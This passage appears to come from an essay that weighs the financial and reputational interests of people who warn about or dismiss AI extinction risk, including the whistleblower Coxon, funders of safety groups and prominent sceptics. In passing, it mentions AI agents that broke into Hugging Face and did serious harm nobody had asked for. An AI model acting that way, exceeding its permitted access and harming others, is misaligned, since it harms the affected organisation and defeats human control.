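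The letter does show that by July 2026 employees of some frontier companies could voice serious concern and keep their jobs. Several did so again in September. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving. He may well have meant it, but nobody could accept the offer, so he gave up nothing by making it. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would burn their equity once the company's listing had made them rich.

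Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. The remaining 20% would be worth $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. The pledge reduces the founders' personal interest in the share price, but that interest is still very large. They may also want the price to rise so that they have more to give away.

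### The critics' case against Coxon

A resignation can bring fame and a new career. Coxon soon gave interviews to CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED, and he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, as News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports. He later said the response had surprised him. But he must have expected some attention, because the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive about 18 minutes before he posted. In the partisan newsletter article *Follow the Power*, amuse reasonably infers that someone had briefed the newspaper beforehand. A person who sincerely wanted to warn the public would have as much reason to brief a newspaper as one who wanted fame.

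The most damaging claim about Coxon concerns his honesty. The technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with him on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. When the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his whistleblowing, he said, "Not at all."

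If the firm had helped him prepare, that answer was false. If it started work only after he posted, he could defend the answer as narrowly true, but it was still misleading. Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who rejects warnings of extinction, so a connection with the firm doesn't show which side of the debate someone is on.

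A listener who doubts Coxon's honesty should give less weight to his account of private conversations. But other people supported his claim that many AI researchers are afraid. Zeteo quotes Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic and used to work at Google DeepMind, as saying such fears were common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

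Coxon spent four months at Anthropic, which was too short for him to learn much about how the company makes decisions. In Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), the commentator Jordan Schachtel says Coxon was there for less than two months, based partly on a photograph taken at a conference on 8 July. If Schachtel is right, Coxon was more than four months away from receiving any shares, not two, and he misled Axios about his sacrifice. The photograph is weak evidence for this, and an employment record would settle it.

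Some reports made him sound better informed than he was. Fortune's headline described three years at one lab, but he had split that time between two. His longer experience at OpenAI still qualifies him to describe how companies train models and what many of his colleagues thought, but it doesn't make his forecast for the end of the decade reliable.

Townhall reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2022) confirms that such a programme existed and cost about $4.8 million, but doesn't name the recipients.

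If Coxon did receive the scholarship, he was probably interested in the risk before he joined either company. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was a long-time believer who went into the industry and then chose his moment to speak. Goertzel, who is trying to build human-level AI, accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. His theory makes Coxon look sincere but less independent. It also weakens the story of a programmer frightened by the latest models, though Coxon could have been interested in the danger in 2022 and become much more afraid of it by 2026.

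Critics also point to the people who spread Coxon's announcement. Three advocates reposted it within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. According to Townhall, all three run groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

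Parts of this claim are supported. The amuse article lists grants that the fund recommended in 2025, including $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. But the third grant it lists is for the AI Policy Institute, and Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, so that grant supports the claim only if the two organisations are connected. Also, only Kokotajlo of the three runs his group, while Calvin is a general counsel and Wildeford is a head of policy.

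Townhall says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but amuse says that Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Tuna have since moved their stake, worth about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle so that any large profit would go to philanthropy. They therefore don't stand to gain from it personally the way an ordinary investor would.

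Even if every link is real, Anthropic's investors had a reason not to arrange the warning, because it attacked their own company shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Coxon raised the possibility of banning more capable models, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A ban would prevent Anthropic from selling its most valuable future products. Campaigning for one would be a risky way for the investors to get milder rules that kept out competitors, if they hoped for such rules.

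A simpler explanation is that people who fear AI fund and follow one another. Three of the advocates noticed a nearly unused account within minutes, so some of them may have known about the announcement in advance, which would help explain why the warning spread so fast. The amuse article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

The links do weaken the argument from independent agreement. Coxon, Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo don't count as four separate witnesses if they have similar funders and move in the same circles. The Stanford Review makes a related point about the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which received help from two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. Guidelight's leaders include Page Hedley, OpenAI's former policy and ethics adviser, who has long taken part in effective altruism. The organisers' involvement can explain how the letter came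 about, but not why more than a thousand employees signed it.

### The interests of people who dismiss the risk

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses the sceptics' motives. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, argues that people whose careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on the unhindered development of AI find it very hard to accept that their work may be unsafe. He says they fear that one concession could lead to expensive safety work, a moratorium or a ban. He compares them with the tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe.

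He also suggests a non-financial motive, which is that people who take pride in their intelligence may not want to believe that a machine could surpass it.

Yampolskiy's argument is plausible, but it explains less than he suggests. It predicts that company leaders will deny the danger, yet three of the best-known leaders signed the statement on extinction two years after his paper. It also predicts that researchers in industry will be less worried than academics. The AI Impacts surveys did not find this, though they probably under-represented the frontier-lab staff who have the most to lose. Researchers in his own field, AI safety, also have a stake, since they gain funding and influence when people take the risk seriously.

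Four prominent critics of the warnings have clear interests in AI.

- Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing an alternative to large language models. When he says that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, he is also criticising his competitors' products.
- Andrew Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies. He joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, in 2024, so he has had an interest in the success of a company whose warnings he distrusts.
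- Marc Andreessen's investment firm owns stakes in many AI companies, including OpenAI. Light regulation would help most of them.
- David Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. While he advised the White House, he sold some holdings and received ethics waivers that allowed him to work on AI policy while keeping others. In November 2025 the New York Times counted hundreds of remaining stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the suggestion that they influenced him.

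These interests don't explain when LeCun and Ng became sceptical. LeCun was dismissing fears of a robot takeover years before he had his own company, and Ng made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars in 2015, before AI Fund existed. But both already worked for large technology companies, LeCun for Facebook and Ng for Baidu. Their early statements therefore suggest that they are sincere, but are weaker evidence that no employer ever influenced them.

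None of the four has made a sacrifice like Kokotajlo's in order to say that AI is safe. This is weak evidence against their sincerity, because their employers and investors had no reason to punish them for saying it. Gebru did lose her job at Google in 2020, but that came after a dispute over a paper about the harms of language models, not because she rejected fears of extinction.

Researchers also express scepticism when nobody rewards them for it. About 42% of the anonymous respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, so the interests of a few famous investors can't explain most of the doubt among researchers.

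Sceptics should be judged by the same standard as people who warn about AI risk. A financial stake is a reason to give someone's testimony less weight, but it doesn't make their arguments weaker. If Ng asks readers to trust his judgement that the dangers are unrealistic, they can fairly take his investments into account. But LeCun argues that a desire to dominate evolved in social animals and that engineers don't need to build it into a machine. Readers can judge this argument without considering his company, by comparing it with the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources, whether or not it wants to dominate anyone.

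Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI is not alive and so cannot want to kill anybody. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not alive either, and they still did serious harm that nobody had asked for. This is a better reply than a list of his investments, which does not address his argument.

### Comparing the rewards

Almost every group can gain something by warning and something by dismissing the danger.

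| Group | What they have at stake | Rewards for warning | Rewards for dismissing the risk | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Up to billions of dollars in shares | A reputation for care, and possibly rules that burden rivals | Lighter rules and faster product launches | Unclear |
| Company employees | Salary, and often shares that make up much of their wealth | Respect from worried colleagues, and a large audience for a few | Good relations with managers and a higher share price | Reassurance or silence |
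| Former employees | Any shares they kept, and their chances of being rehired | Press attention and jobs at non-profits | Investors for a new company and good relations with the old one | Alarm for those without shares, unclear for the rest |
| Academics | Reputation and research funding, usually with few or no shares | Safety grants, press attention and advisory posts | Respect from sceptical colleagues, industry funding and press attention as a critic | Unclear |
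| Investors | From small stakes to billions of dollars | Protection for a company they own if rules hurt its rivals | Higher valuations and lower costs for their companies | Mostly reassurance |

The conduct of company leaders shows why it is unclear whether they gain more by warning about AI risk or by dismissing it. OpenAI endorsed a letter calling for a slowdown, while its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the political committee that opposes state AI laws. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), by October he had told staff that he had no plans to give another $25 million and that the matter had become "so much of a distraction". An executive who campaigns for light rules may damage the company's reputation.

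Former employees can remain financially tied to a company for years. One researcher who left OpenAI to found a start-up told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity, which he could not yet sell, was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. If he warned the public effectively, he could reduce his wealth and alarm potential investors in his new company. A former employee with no shares and no plans to return to the industry has much less to lose. Warning may also bring an unknown researcher publicity, since television producers are unlikely to invite one to say that everything is fine.

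Donations can give academics and non-profits conflicting financial incentives. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next large increase in such funding depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Researchers could therefore win grants by studying the dangers, but more grant money will be available if the companies they criticise prosper.

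Most of the financial incentive is to reassure, because shares in AI companies are worth far more than all the grants and book contracts available to people who warn. Warning probably attracts more attention than reassurance, at least for people without an established audience. These rewards can't be added together, because a reputation has no agreed price and people value money and attention differently. Many employees can also say nothing, which is usually safer than warning or reassuring.

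Anthropic's employees may soon provide a test of financial motives. KSL reports that many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, a warning that lowers the share price also lowers their wealth. If worried employees have been staying quiet to protect the value of their shares, more of them should speak out after selling. If employees have been issuing warnings to raise the share price, those who have sold should lose interest in the subject.
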